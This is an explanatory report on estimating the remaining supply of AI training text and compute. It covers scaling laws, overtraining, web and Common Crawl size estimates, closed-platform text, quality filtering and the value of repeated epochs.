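# How much training data and compute is left for AI, and how it is estimated

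## What can run out when AI systems are trained?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek build these models in stages, and the first stage, pre-training, uses by far the most text. During pre-training, a program feeds the model a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. Developers have increased the amount of text and computation they use year after year. Because the supply of written text and AI chips is limited, researchers try to estimate how much text and computing power is left and how long this growth can continue.

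### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

The pieces of text, called tokens, include whole words and fragments of longer ones. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI of the stock of public text, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that a token averages about 0.8 of an English word. The ratio depends on the text and the software that splits it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 of a word per token. Villalobos and colleagues explain that counting words directly would be worse, because some languages put no spaces between words and computer code has no clear words at all. File size is no better, since it depends on how the file is compressed.

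A model's dataset size is the number of distinct tokens in its training set. An epoch is one full pass through that set (this report always calls the organisation Epoch AI by its full name). If a developer trains a model for two epochs on 1 trillion distinct tokens, the dataset size is 1 trillion tokens, but the model processes 2 trillion. Stocks of text should be compared with dataset size, since the number of tokens processed also counts repeats and instead helps determine the compute used in training.

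Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training consists of changing them. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a short count gives the FLOP that pre-training needs. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4. So Kaplan and colleagues arrive at 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

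$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, including one that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in $N$. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while later work counted all parameters. The choice matters mostly for tiny models.

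### How much text a compute budget calls for

For a fixed $C$, a developer can train a larger model or use more tokens, but not both. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended the larger model. They found that the best dataset size grows only as $C^{0.27}$, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about 3.5 times as much text. If that result had held up, few people would now worry about running out of text. Developers followed the 2020 advice for a while, and trained several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 on roughly 300 billion tokens each, even though the models differed greatly in size.

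Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the earlier advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to find the best split of compute between model size and data. First, they trained each model size on several amounts of text and noted which run had the lowest error at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest error for each. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results. The best dataset size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.50}$, $C^{0.51}$ and $C^{0.54}$ respectively. They attributed the disagreement with the earlier work partly to its smaller models and partly to its training schedule, which was the same for runs of every length and made short runs look worse than they needed to.

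Hoffmann and colleagues tested this directly by training a model called Chinchilla. They used the same compute budget as for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. This was their only comparison at large scale, which they list as a limitation.

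The fitted formula makes it clear why text and parameters should grow together:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's average prediction error. $E$ is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and minimizing $L$ gives $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. In practice $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so $D/N \approx (B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, which does not depend on the compute budget $C$. With the values in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), $\alpha \approx 0.35$ and $B \approx 2.85A$, this ratio is about 20.

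Compute-optimal training, the split that gives the best model for a given training compute, therefore takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Take a model of 100 billion parameters. It needs 20 × 100 billion = 2 trillion tokens, and the compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2e24 FLOP (1.2e24 is shorthand for 1.2 × 10²⁴). Now multiply the budget by 100. The best model has 1 trillion parameters and needs 20 trillion tokens, ten times as many of each. In general

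$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

so the need for text grows with the square root of compute.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than its wide use suggests. At Gopher's compute budget, the first method of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an optimal model size of 67 billion parameters. Their third method gives 40 billion, which by the 6ND rule means about 60 tokens per parameter. The optimal ratio seems to be lower for better text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 on two collections of web text, with no trend as compute rises, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 results, cites another finding in the same direction. The uncertainty has a smaller effect on forecasts of text use, because the text needed for a given amount of compute grows only with the square root of the ratio.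 Compared with a ratio of 20, a ratio of 11 lowers the text needed by about a quarter, and a ratio of 60 raises it by about 70%.

### Overtraining

In practice, developers depart from the rule by much more than that. Compute-optimal training minimises error for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. A company with many users therefore has a reason to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal so that it takes less compute to run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) argues that a developer uses the extra training compute only once but saves compute on every token served. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that when users have a model attempt the same problem many times, a smaller model can make more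 attempts with the same compute.

In the worked example, a developer with the same 1.2e24 FLOP could choose 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The model would have about 45 billion parameters and need about 4.5 trillion tokens. It would cost less than half as much to run and would be somewhat less capable. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining by 5x, since the ratio is five times the optimal one. The text needed rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Not every paper uses the multiplier this way. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* lists Llama-2-7B at about 290× the recommended ratio, but 2 trillion tokens over 7 billion parameters is about 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended 20.

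The table compares several models with the rule. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one shows how much text a compute-optimal model would have needed at the same training compute.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the 6ND rule | Tokens at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 5.0e23 | 1.3 trillion |
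| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2e23 | 1.5 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3e24 | 4.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0e24 | 3.1 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 700 | 4.2e24 | 3.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 650 | 9.4e24 | 5.6 trillion |

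Training Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, used about the same amount of compute as training Chinchilla, but Llama 3 8B was trained on more than ten times as much text. Compute alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much text a model was trained on.

The last three models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its ratio of training tokens to total parameters is exactly 20. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* argues for counting only active parameters, since they determine how much compute it takes to train and run the model. It also notes that the best ratio for such models is probably higher than 20, and concludes that some of the apparent overtraining, but not most of it,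 is good design.

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider survey of 257 models, which it checked against their developers' reports. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. These figures count repeated passes over the same data, so the datasets may be smaller than they imply. The lower ratio for larger models fits a remark by Villalobos and colleagues that developers overtrain their largest models less because overtraining those costs the most.

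### Ore, text and chips

The phrase "running out" comes from mining and drilling, and it doesn't fit text or chips very well. When a smelter processes a tonne of copper ore, there is one tonne less for everyone else, so the amount left in a deposit is its original size minus everything mined from it.

Text can be reused after a model is trained on it. If Meta trains a model on Wikipedia, DeepSeek can use the same articles the next day, and Meta can use them again a year later. The total amount of text that all developers have ever used therefore doesn't determine how much remains. When Villalobos and colleagues write that the stock of text will be exhausted, they mean that a single training run would use all of it. They compare the largest training dataset with the stock, which they estimate at some hundreds of trillions of tokens. Once the two are equal, developers can keep training models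 on the full stock, but they can no longer give each new model much more fresh text than the last one had.

The scarce resource with chips is time. A chip can perform only so many FLOP per second, so a training run needs enough chips for enough seconds. If a chip achieves 4e14 FLOP per second in actual use (an assumed round figure), the worked example of 1.2e24 FLOP takes 3 billion chip-seconds, which is 95 years on one chip or three and a half days on 10,000. Two developers can train on the same text at the same moment, but they cannot both use the same hour of the same chip, and an idle hour cannot be recovered. Chips also fail, and owners retire working ones when newer models do the same job for less money and electricity. Developers are therefore limited this year by the installed stock of chips, and later by the rate of additions, less retirements, rather than by a fixed total of compute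 that training uses up.

### Why forecasters care

Larger training runs have been a main source of progress in AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. If all of that had gone into compute-optimal pre-training, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. When compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed grows by a factor of √5, or a little over twofold a year, and faster if overtraining increases. A forecast that extends the trend assumes that the supply of both compute and text will keep up.

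If the supply of text stops growing first, developers can still train larger models on the same dataset, which is the reverse of overtraining. In the formula for $L$, the parameter penalty keeps shrinking but $B/D^{\beta}$ stays constant, so the gains diminish. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model can improve performance by as much as up to about a hundredfold increase in compute would under normal scaling, before the gains level off. They expect developers to find other sources of data or ways to learn more from less data.

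Training compute is growing faster than the supply of AI chips, and this depends on trends that cannot continue. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5 times a year. Longer runs make up part of the difference. Training time has grown about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027. The rest, very roughly another 1.4 times a year, has to come from putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run or from using them better. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this share cannot rise forever. Once these other sources of growth run out, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

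Researchers disagree on whether data or compute is the tighter limit. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that developers had so far met no major limit except the supply of chips. In November 2026 Huang and colleagues wrote that high-quality text has replaced compute as the limit on pre-training, a premise they took from earlier work and did not measure. The two papers also cover different text. The 2024 estimate includes all public text good enough to train on, while Huang and colleagues mean only the best of it, which they think excludes most web text.

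## How is the amount of human-written text estimated?

Researchers estimate the amount of human-written text from things they can count. One method multiplies the number of web pages by the average amount of text on a page. Another multiplies the number of internet users by the average amount of text each one writes. Villalobos and colleagues used both methods and estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds about 510 trillion tokens, and that the whole web, including closed platforms, holds about 3,100 trillion. Both figures are raw stocks, meaning they are not adjusted for poor quality or for repeated use in training, and they exclude images and video.

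The estimates focus on the web because other collections are much smaller. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a release of scanned public domain books from Harvard Library, has 242 billion tokens in 983,004 volumes, or about 246,000 tokens per volume. Matching the estimate for the indexed web would take about 2 billion volumes of that length.

### Counting pages with a search engine

The web has no definite number of pages because many sites generate pages on request. *Index size and estimation* gives the example of a Yahoo address that returned a valid page whatever the visitor typed after the slash. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated the number of pages in Google's index, the collection the search engine draws its results from. They adapted a method that van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder ran daily for almost nine years and described in *Estimating search engine index size variability*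 (2016).

The method starts from a large sample of web pages and the share of them that contain a given word. A program then searches for the word and records how many results the search engine reports. If half the sample pages contain "are", and the engine reports 1 million pages with "are", the index should have about 2 million pages. In general

$$|C| = d_C(w) \times \frac{|T|}{d_T(w)}$$

where $|C|$ is the size of the index, $d_C(w)$ the number of results for the word $w$, $|T|$ the number of pages in the sample, and $d_T(w)$ the number of those that contain $w$.

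An estimate based on one word can be misleading, so van den Bosch and colleagues averaged the estimates from 28 "pivot words", ranging from very common ones such as "and" to rare ones such as "reticular". Their sample was 531,624 pages from DMOZ, a directory of websites. When they tested the method on collections of known size, its estimates were within 1.3% for other DMOZ pages and 3.6% for Wikipedia, but 126% too high for an archive of *New York Times* articles. The articles were longer than the sample pages (837 words versus 478), and longer texts are more likely to contain any given word. The method can therefore work well if the sample resembles the search engine's index, but this is hard to check for Google.

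Villalobos and colleagues used 100 pivot words and took their frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web documents. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. This interval shows how much the estimates from different words vary. If the errors of the 100 words were independent, the median would be accurate to within roughly 17%, and the interval would be far too wide as a measure of the median's uncertainty.

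However, the errors for different words are correlated. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that Google's reported counts for all words rose and fell together. Their estimates of its index ranged from under 2 billion to 49.4 billion pages, and 20 of Google's 24 announced changes to its systems coincided with a spike or step in the estimates. Search engines also tend to estimate the number of results from the part of the index they have searched, instead of counting every match. Using more pivot words would not reduce these errors, so it seems right to keep the wide interval.

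The 2024 figure is five times the highest earlier one, which Villalobos and colleagues attribute mostly to the source of the counts. They used Google's Custom Search JSON API, a service that lets programs send searches, which gave result counts about twice as high as the ordinary results page. But halving the 2024 median of 250 billion pages to correct for this still leaves 125 billion, two and a half times the earlier peak. De Kunder's *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*, a site that still runs a version of the original method and publishes a daily estimate, put the indexed web at a minimum of 3.98 billion pages on 15 January 2025, about a sixtieth of the 2024 median. The site subtracts too much for the overlap between search engines, but with two engines this error could at most halve the total.

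Court testimony favours the higher figure. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer asked Pandurang Nayak of Google whether the index had about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied that he did not know the specific number, "but maybe". His answer only weakly confirms the lawyer's number, but it does suggest an index of hundreds of billions of pages, and 400 billion is well inside the interval.

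Researchers may not be able to repeat the measurement for much longer. De Kunder's site has received no data from Google since that day in January 2025. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page says the service is closed to new customers and will end on 1 January 2027. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* says customers who need full-web search can ask about another product.

### From pages to tokens

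To turn pages into tokens, Villalobos and colleagues needed the length of an average page. They measured it in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit organisation has collected since 2008. The plain text of an average page grew from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and they used 7,000. (A byte holds one letter of English. The full page, with its code and scripts, is 10 to 20 times larger.) At about 4 bytes a token, the indexed web has

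$$250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000 \div 4 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

or 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

The difference arises because the published figure is the median of many random draws from a probability distribution for each input, rather than the product of the three values. Two of the input intervals are lopsided in ways that raise the estimate. The page count could be 4.8 times as large as 250 billion but only 2.5 times smaller, and the bytes per token could be half of 4 but only a quarter higher. Fitting a symmetrical log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to the ends of each interval changes the middle values to 346 billion pages and 3.2 bytes per token, and raises the median to about 775 trillion tokens. The published median falls between that figure and the simple product.

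The formula also includes a factor for growth since a base year, and three years of 5% growth alone would raise 440 trillion to about 510 trillion. The printed numbers fit either explanation. Which one is correct matters little, because the two medians differ by 17% while the ends of the published interval differ by a factor of 16.

The table shows how much each input matters. Every row after the first changes one input and keeps the others at their point values.

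| Input | Raw stock of the indexed web |
|---|---|
| Point values | 440 trillion tokens |
| 100 billion pages | 175 trillion |
| 125 billion pages (counts from Google's results page) | 220 trillion |
| 400 billion pages (the lawyer's figure) | 700 trillion |
| 1,200 billion pages | 2,100 trillion |
| 6,100 or 8,200 bytes a page | 380 or 510 trillion |
| 5 or 2 bytes a token | 350 or 875 trillion |

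Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the page count, which accounts for about 87% of the variance on a logarithmic scale under the log-normal fits described above. Page length accounts for only about 1%. Better measurements of page length or tokenization would therefore hardly narrow the estimate.

The remaining 12% comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. On 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb, three older tokenizers averaged 621 to 653 tokens a page, a difference of 5%. The kind of text matters more: OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 averages 4.41 characters per token on web pages from RefinedWeb, 3.78 on computer code, 2.25 on mathematics problems and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. A stock of mostly English prose therefore has fewer tokens per character than one with a lot of mathematics or Chinese.

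The page count could also be too low because Common Crawl may underrepresent non-English pages. About 45% of its pages are in English, but Villalobos and colleagues cite another estimate that only about 20% of web content is in English. If the lower share is right and the missing pages are all non-English, the web is about 2.25 times larger than they calculated. That would raise their estimate from 440 trillion tokens to almost 1,000 trillion, which is still inside the interval.

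### Common Crawl

Most open training datasets are based on Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues give two very different counts of its size, over 250 billion pages and 75 billion unique addresses. The larger figure is the number of captures. The crawler adds a capture to the archive each time it downloads a page, even if it downloaded the same address in an earlier crawl. Common Crawl separates captures into new addresses, revisits and duplicates within one crawl. Duplicates are rare; for the March 2025 crawl, for example, Common Crawl reports 1.518 billion captures of 1.510 billion addresses on generic domains such as .com. Almost all of the gap between the two counts must therefore come from revisits, and the crawler had captured each address a little over three times on average.

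The estimate of the stock uses addresses:

$$75 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000 \div 4 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{14}$$

This matches the published median of 130 trillion tokens (95% interval 100 to 260 trillion). Counting captures instead of unique addresses would have given 440 trillion, most of it repeated text. Counting unique addresses is also imperfect, because it misses text added when a page changes between visits and counts the same text more than once when it appears at different addresses. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an older finding that about a third of all web pages are duplicates of one another.

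The archive has since grown to over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl, which says it adds 3 to 5 billion new pages a month. But its release notes show smaller monthly numbers. Common Crawl reported 2.74 billion pages in its April 2025 crawl. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion, of which 0.7 billion came from addresses the crawler had never visited. *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 636 million new addresses, and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 479 million.

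Common Crawl runs ten to twelve crawls a year, so these figures imply 6 to 7 billion new addresses annually, or 11 to 13 trillion tokens at 7,000 bytes a page. If that rate has held since the 2024 count, Common Crawl now has very roughly 90 billion unique addresses and 160 trillion tokens. That would be about a fifth more than in 2024, but the rate of increase may depend as much on the crawler's capacity as on the growth of the web.

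Many of the captured pages contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. Of 194.9 billion captures, 112.7 billion, or 58%, loaded successfully and had at least 500 characters of main text after software removed menus and other standard elements. The text is therefore concentrated in fewer pages than the total count suggests. This does not reduce the raw stock by 42%, because the average of 7,000 bytes per page already takes short pages into account.

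### Does the web still grow?

A forecast also needs the rate at which the stock of text grows, and the evidence on that rate conflicts. Van den Bosch and colleagues found large swings but no upward trend in the size of Google's index between 2006 and 2015, even though people add pages to the web all the time. Villalobos and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the lack of an upward trend.

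Link rot is the loss of web pages when owners delete them, move them or let their sites lapse. Studies mostly find that between 2% and 16% of links break in a year, though some of these links lead to content that has merely moved. If an index of 250 billion pages loses 10% of them each year and stays the same size, people must be adding about 25 billion pages a year. The amount of text that a crawler could have saved over the years therefore keeps rising, even though the number of live pages does not. A developer with an old archive still has the lost pages, so link rot reduces the stock of text only where nobody kept a copy.

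Google may also be limiting the size of its index, for reasons of cost or quality, and removing the least useful pages as better ones appear. Nayak's testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia gives this some support. He said that the number of documents had come down for a period, and that Google can improve the index without making it larger by removing junk. If this is the main cause, the index is a poor measure of growth, because its size depends on Google's decisions as well as on what people publish.

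The remaining possibility is that the sample is biased. Most new internet users live in non-Western countries, and Google and Common Crawl may cover the web in those countries less well, which would make them miss much of the growth.

The growth of online text has not been measured directly, so it is estimated from indirect measures. Global internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, which serves as an upper limit because most traffic comes from people reading or watching. The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year, Wikipedia's page count grows by 2.6%, and the amount of text on an average page has grown by 2% to 4%. The upper half of the range for link rot suggests growth of around 10%, but double-digit growth would require the average user to produce more each year, and the number of tweets per user, for example, has stayed roughly constant. The final estimate is growth of 0% to 10%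 a year.

Over ten years, growth of 10% a year would multiply the stock by 2.6, and growth of 20% would multiply it by 6.2. These results differ by a factor of 2.4, which is about how much training datasets have grown every year. Even a large error in the growth rate of the web therefore makes little difference to how quickly training datasets catch up with it.

Growth in pages is also no longer the same as growth in human writing, because AI now produces some of the text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages with enough text to analyze in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They ran two AI-text detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrected for false alarms using pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. The share was 33% on English-only pages and 17% on pages without any English. The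 overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

These results imply that the share of pages without AI text fell from about 89% in January 2025 to 76% in August 2026, a decline of about 9% a year. The total number of pages would have to grow by about 10% a year to keep the number without AI text constant, which is the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues chose. The comparison somewhat undercounts human writing, since a page that a person wrote and a model only edited counts as AI text. Older human text also remains in the archives. Still, the flow of new, wholly human text may well be shrinking, which the 2024 growth range does not allow for.

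### Counting the writers

The population method avoids search engines entirely. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text people uploaded in 2024, assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, and added up the years:

$$S(y) = D_{2024} \int_{1950}^{y} \frac{U(x)}{U(2024)}\,dx$$

$S(y)$ is the stock in year $y$, $D_{2024}$ is the text uploaded in 2024, and $U(x)$ is the number of internet users in year $x$. $U$ is the United Nations' population figures multiplied by an S-shaped curve for the share of people online, which passes 50% in 2016. An S-shaped curve also fitted the slowing growth of Reddit posts better than the alternatives tested.

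User statistics from large platforms suggest that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. The total stock, built up over many decades, is estimated at 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. This is only about ten and a half times the 2024 amount because there were far fewer users in the past.

Dividing the annual figure by about 5 billion users gives between 80 and 220 words per person per day. This is plausible for all the typing people do online, but very high for what they publish. The estimate includes closed platforms, so the authors use it as an upper limit for the indexed web, though it is a loose one. The two intervals barely overlap, between 1,900 and 2,100 trillion tokens, and the population method could not reveal an error of a factor of two or three in the page count.

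### Closed platforms and private messages

Much of the difference between the two estimates is text that search engines cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of this text in an appendix, starting with Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. For each platform, they multiplied the number of users or posts by average length and by years of operation, then divided by the platform's share of web traffic to scale the result up to all such platforms. They added Reddit, which is public, as a check. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the four results, which a single very large value affects less than it would an ordinary average.

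Several of the totals don't follow from the inputs beside them. The table shows the totals recalculated from those inputs, using 12 tokens for an Instagram post, the midpoint of the printed range of 8 to 16.

| Platform | Printed inputs | Tokens a year, printed | Tokens a year, recomputed | Scaled-up stock, printed | Scaled-up stock, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users, each with one post (60 tokens) and five comments (26 tokens) a month | 10 trillion | 6.8 trillion | 3,000 trillion | 1,900 trillion |
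| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute | 0.8 trillion | 0.42 trillion | 580 trillion | 280 trillion |
| Twitter | 300 million users, 1.3 posts a day, 7 tokens each | 1.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1,370 trillion | 920 trillion |
| Reddit | 60,000 posts (48 tokens) and 500,000 comments (21 tokens) a day | 0.075 trillion | 0.005 trillion | 140 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Geometric mean | | | | 760 trillion | 250 trillion |

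Generous rounding could explain the gap for Facebook and Twitter, since the estimate is one its authors expect to be right only to an order of magnitude. The Instagram passage contains a clear error, because 66,000 posts a minute is about 95 million a day, but the appendix says 100 million a year. Even after correcting this, the printed total is about twice what the inputs give. For Reddit, either the total is 15 times too high for its inputs or the printed daily counts are too low.

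Together the corrections cut the estimate for closed platforms to a third, and most of the reduction comes from correcting Reddit. Correcting the other three platforms and leaving Reddit as printed gives a mean of 510 trillion. Dropping Reddit, which seems reasonable because it is not a closed platform, gives a corrected mean of about 790 trillion for the other three, close to the published value. The recomputed results for single platforms range from 8 to 1,900 trillion, so a platform's share of web traffic is a very poor guide to how much text it holds.

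The estimate for messaging apps has an error in the other direction. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and the average message in a WhatsApp sample had 5.66 words. The appendix multiplies this by 0.8 to get 4.5 tokens. But a token is 0.8 of a word, so the word count should be divided by 0.8, which gives 7.1 tokens. This correction raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion, and the accumulated stock from about 1,000 trillion to 1,600 trillion.

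This may also affect the population method, which draws on the same appendix. The corrected figure for messages alone is above the low end of the 180 to 500 trillion tokens that people are estimated to have uploaded in 2024. If that estimate included the uncorrected figure, the correction adds about 95 trillion tokens a year and raises the stock for the whole web from 3,100 trillion to around 4,100 trillion, again within the published interval. A large part of that stock, perhaps most of it, would then be private messages. Villalobos and colleagues say that training on such text would be a grave violation of privacy.

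The corrections almost cancel out. The indexed web, closed platforms and messaging apps add up to about 2,270 trillion tokens with the printed medians and about 2,360 trillion with the recomputed ones, but the share from messages rises from less than half to two-thirds.

Email is the least certain part. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, or about 100 trillion a year. The authors assume that 10% are unique and that those average 50 words, which gives 625 trillion tokens (here they correctly divide by 0.8 to convert words to tokens). They compare this with the stock of text on closed platforms, although it covers only a single year of email. It also exceeds the top of their range for everything uploaded in 2024, 500 trillion tokens, so that range evidently leaves out most email. Ten years of email at that rate would be over 6,000 trillion tokens, more than twice the total for the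 indexed web, closed platforms and messaging apps together. If only 1% of emails are unique, the ten-year total would be about 600 trillion.

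## How much of that text is good enough, and how often can it be reused?

Much of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens of text is spam, boilerplate or copies, and training on it does little good, but developers can train on the good text more than once. Epoch AI adjusts the raw stock for both. Removing low-quality text cuts it to roughly a fifth, and counting the value of repeated passes multiplies what is left by three to five. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

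### Quality as something to test

Researchers have no agreed measure of text quality. In their 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues sorted text by source and treated books and Wikipedia as high quality. Under their later working definition, one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar dataset size. Researchers can then test how much text is usable by removing the text that looks worst, training a model on the rest, and finding how much they can remove before the model gets worse.

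Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, showed that ordinary web pages can be good enough. They started from Common Crawl's archive, blocked a list of 4.6 million domains, extracted the main text of each page and kept only English, which left 48% of the documents. Simple rules then removed highly repetitive pages, lists of keywords and stray lines such as navigation buttons, which left 23%. Finally, they removed near-duplicate pages and long passages that appeared word for word elsewhere, which halved the data again. The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, has about 5 trillion tokens.

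Models of up to 7.5 billion parameters were trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered and deduplicated web text, and tested on as many as 18 tasks. At equal compute, they beat public models trained on The Pile, which mixes web text with books, technical papers and other curated sources. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), filtering alone closes the gap with The Pile, and deduplication then puts RefinedWeb ahead. The advantage probably doesn't extend to programming, because The Pile includes code and web crawls contain very little.

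Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested how much more text a developer could remove after applying such rules. They scored each piece of text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. They then kept the 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text with the lowest, middle or highest scores, and trained a new model on each selection. For models of 124 million parameters, keeping the middle 50% worked best, improving perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% over the full dataset. Keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity worked poorly. Pruning also helped at 1.5 billion parameters.

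### The usable share

Villalobos and colleagues concluded from these results, with 95% certainty, that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. The range is a judgement, and its lower end is based on a misreading. They say in a footnote that Marion and colleagues first filtered Common Crawl down to 20% of its size and then pruned half of that, leaving 10%. But Marion and colleagues chose the 20% at random to save computation, without regard to quality.

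The share of text that survives filtering is also uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues say that Penedo and colleagues' filters removed about 30% of the text, while Penedo and colleagues write that filtering removed around half of the documents. If filtering keeps 50% to 70% of the text and pruning keeps half of the rest, the usable share is 25% to 35%. If pruning keeps only the middle 30%, the usable share is 15% to 21%. Both results fall inside the published range, so the misreading has little effect on the final figure.

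Duplicates are a more serious problem. The usable share applies to deduplicated text, but the estimate of 510 trillion tokens includes duplicate pages. Deduplication removed about half of the filtered text in RefinedWeb, and an older estimate is that a third of web pages are duplicates. Google may already leave some copies out of its index, so the correction needed could be smaller than either figure.

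RefinedWeb offers a rough check on the 10% to 40% range. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, of which about 45%, or 58 trillion, should be English. The 5 trillion tokens left in RefinedWeb after filtering and deduplication are about 9% of that, slightly below the range. This probably underestimates the share of usable text a little, because Penedo and colleagues used strict settings and deliberately left out Wikipedia and other well-known sources that developers add separately.

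### The value of a repeated pass

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what happens when a developer runs out of fresh text and repeats the old. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. Their formula assumes that a model learns a fixed fraction of the information in a token each time it processes it, so every pass is worth a constant fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation,

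$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$D'$ is the effective dataset size, the number of fresh tokens that would produce an equally good model in one pass. $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, and $R$ is the number of repeats, one less than the number of epochs. $R^{*}$ is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Fitting the formula to 182 of the runs gave $R^{*} \approx 15.4$, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

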